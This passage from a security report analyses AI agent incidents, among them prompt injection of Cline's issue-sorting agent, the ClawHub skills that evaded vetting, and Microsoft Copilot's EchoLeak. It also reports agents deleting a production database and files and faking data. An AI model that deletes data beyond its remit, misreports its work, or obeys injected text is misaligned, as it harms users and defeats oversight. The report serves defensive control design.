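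The Cline case also shows that a model's resistance to injection is a weak substitute for narrow access. The sorting agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but Khan's injected instruction worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's repository. The request looked like a routine installation step, and the agent had the tools to carry it out. If the agent had only been able to read issues and add labels, the same text would have done very little.

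The ClawHub incident is less clear. Vetting would have helped most, but automated vetting is a form of detection, and Unit 42 showed that it can be evaded. A short approved list avoids this problem by blocking everything that nobody has reviewed. An organisation can maintain such a list for ten skills, but a marketplace with more than 10,000 cannot review each one by hand, and an individual user may not know what to look for. Scanning for known malware is therefore still worthwhile.

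Separation also has to be complete. Microsoft restricted outside connections but permitted a service that could relay them. Cline restricted the sorting agent's permissions but let it share storage with a more powerful job. In both cases the developers had put a limit outside the model, as David C advises, but an indirect route bypassed it. A baseline that requires separation should therefore also require somebody to look for such routes.

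Another kind of detection, reading a security inbox, could have prevented the Cline release and may have been the easiest control available. Khan found suspicious failures in the publishing job between 31 January and 3 February. If those failures mark the theft of the credentials, Cline had about 30 days after the first report to prevent the theft.

### Why these cases cannot rank the controls

In hindsight, every missing control looks decisive. EchoLeak needed four steps in a row, so a working control at any one of them would have stopped it, but that doesn't show which of the four an organisation should add first. An attacker who finds one route blocked may also find another. Reddy and Gujral's timeline shows that Aim Labs explored a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, as well as the Teams route it finally used, so closing the Teams route earlier might only have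 delayed the discovery.

Incidents also reveal little about a control's drawbacks. EchoLeak shows the benefit of ignoring external email, but not the thousands of ordinary questions that Copilot could then no longer answer.

The biggest gap in the public record is the attacks that controls prevented. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious emails to companies with the same two controls. A filter stops 990, and a limit on outgoing data stops nine of the remaining ten. The public would learn only of the one attack that got past both controls, and the filter would seem useless. The four cases here have the same bias. They count against filters partly because the attacks that filters stop are rarely reported.

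The four cases are also not a representative sample, since all of them have unusually detailed accounts and three involve coding tools or add-ons installed by individual users. None involves an agent that pays out money, so they offer little guidance on refund limits. Nobody can calculate how often such failures happen without knowing how many similar agents ran safely over the same period.

Some of the companies describing these incidents also sell security products. Koi offers a tool for checking skills, Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, and Aim Labs recommends its own detector against attacks like EchoLeak. This may affect which remedies they emphasise, though it doesn't make their findings wrong. Cline's admissions of its own mistakes are more persuasive than its claim that no harm resulted, because only the admissions go against its interests.

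### What incident databases add

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, helps readers compare accounts and find similar events. Its entry for Cline, *Incident 1680*, collects Khan's findings, Cline's responses and reports from two security firms. Its entry for Replit, *Incident 1152*, links to a case in which Google's Gemini command-line agent reportedly deleted a user's files. The entry also classifies the Replit incident by type of risk, main cause, timing and intent.

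Neither entry has a field for the controls in place. A researcher who wanted to know how often least privilege was missing would have to read each report, and many don't mention it.

Automated collection can also introduce errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about incidents. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone using that entry to estimate the value of backups would draw the wrong conclusion, because a backup limited the damage.

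The classification that AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board would be more useful. Besides the control that limited the loss, it includes the source of the failure, how and when someone detected it, the configuration involved and the corrective action. It would also cover averted harm, which would partly correct the bias towards failures. Another useful addition would be a field that records whether each relevant control was absent, switched off or defeated. This would distinguish Replit's missing separation from Microsoft's defeated filter.

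Organisations can use these cases without waiting for better databases. The shop could turn each one into a test of its refund agent. It could check whether the test version can reach the live payment service. It could also restore yesterday's orders from a backup without the agent's help, and cancel an access token and then try to use it. Finally, it could send a report to its own security address on a Friday evening and see when somebody answers.
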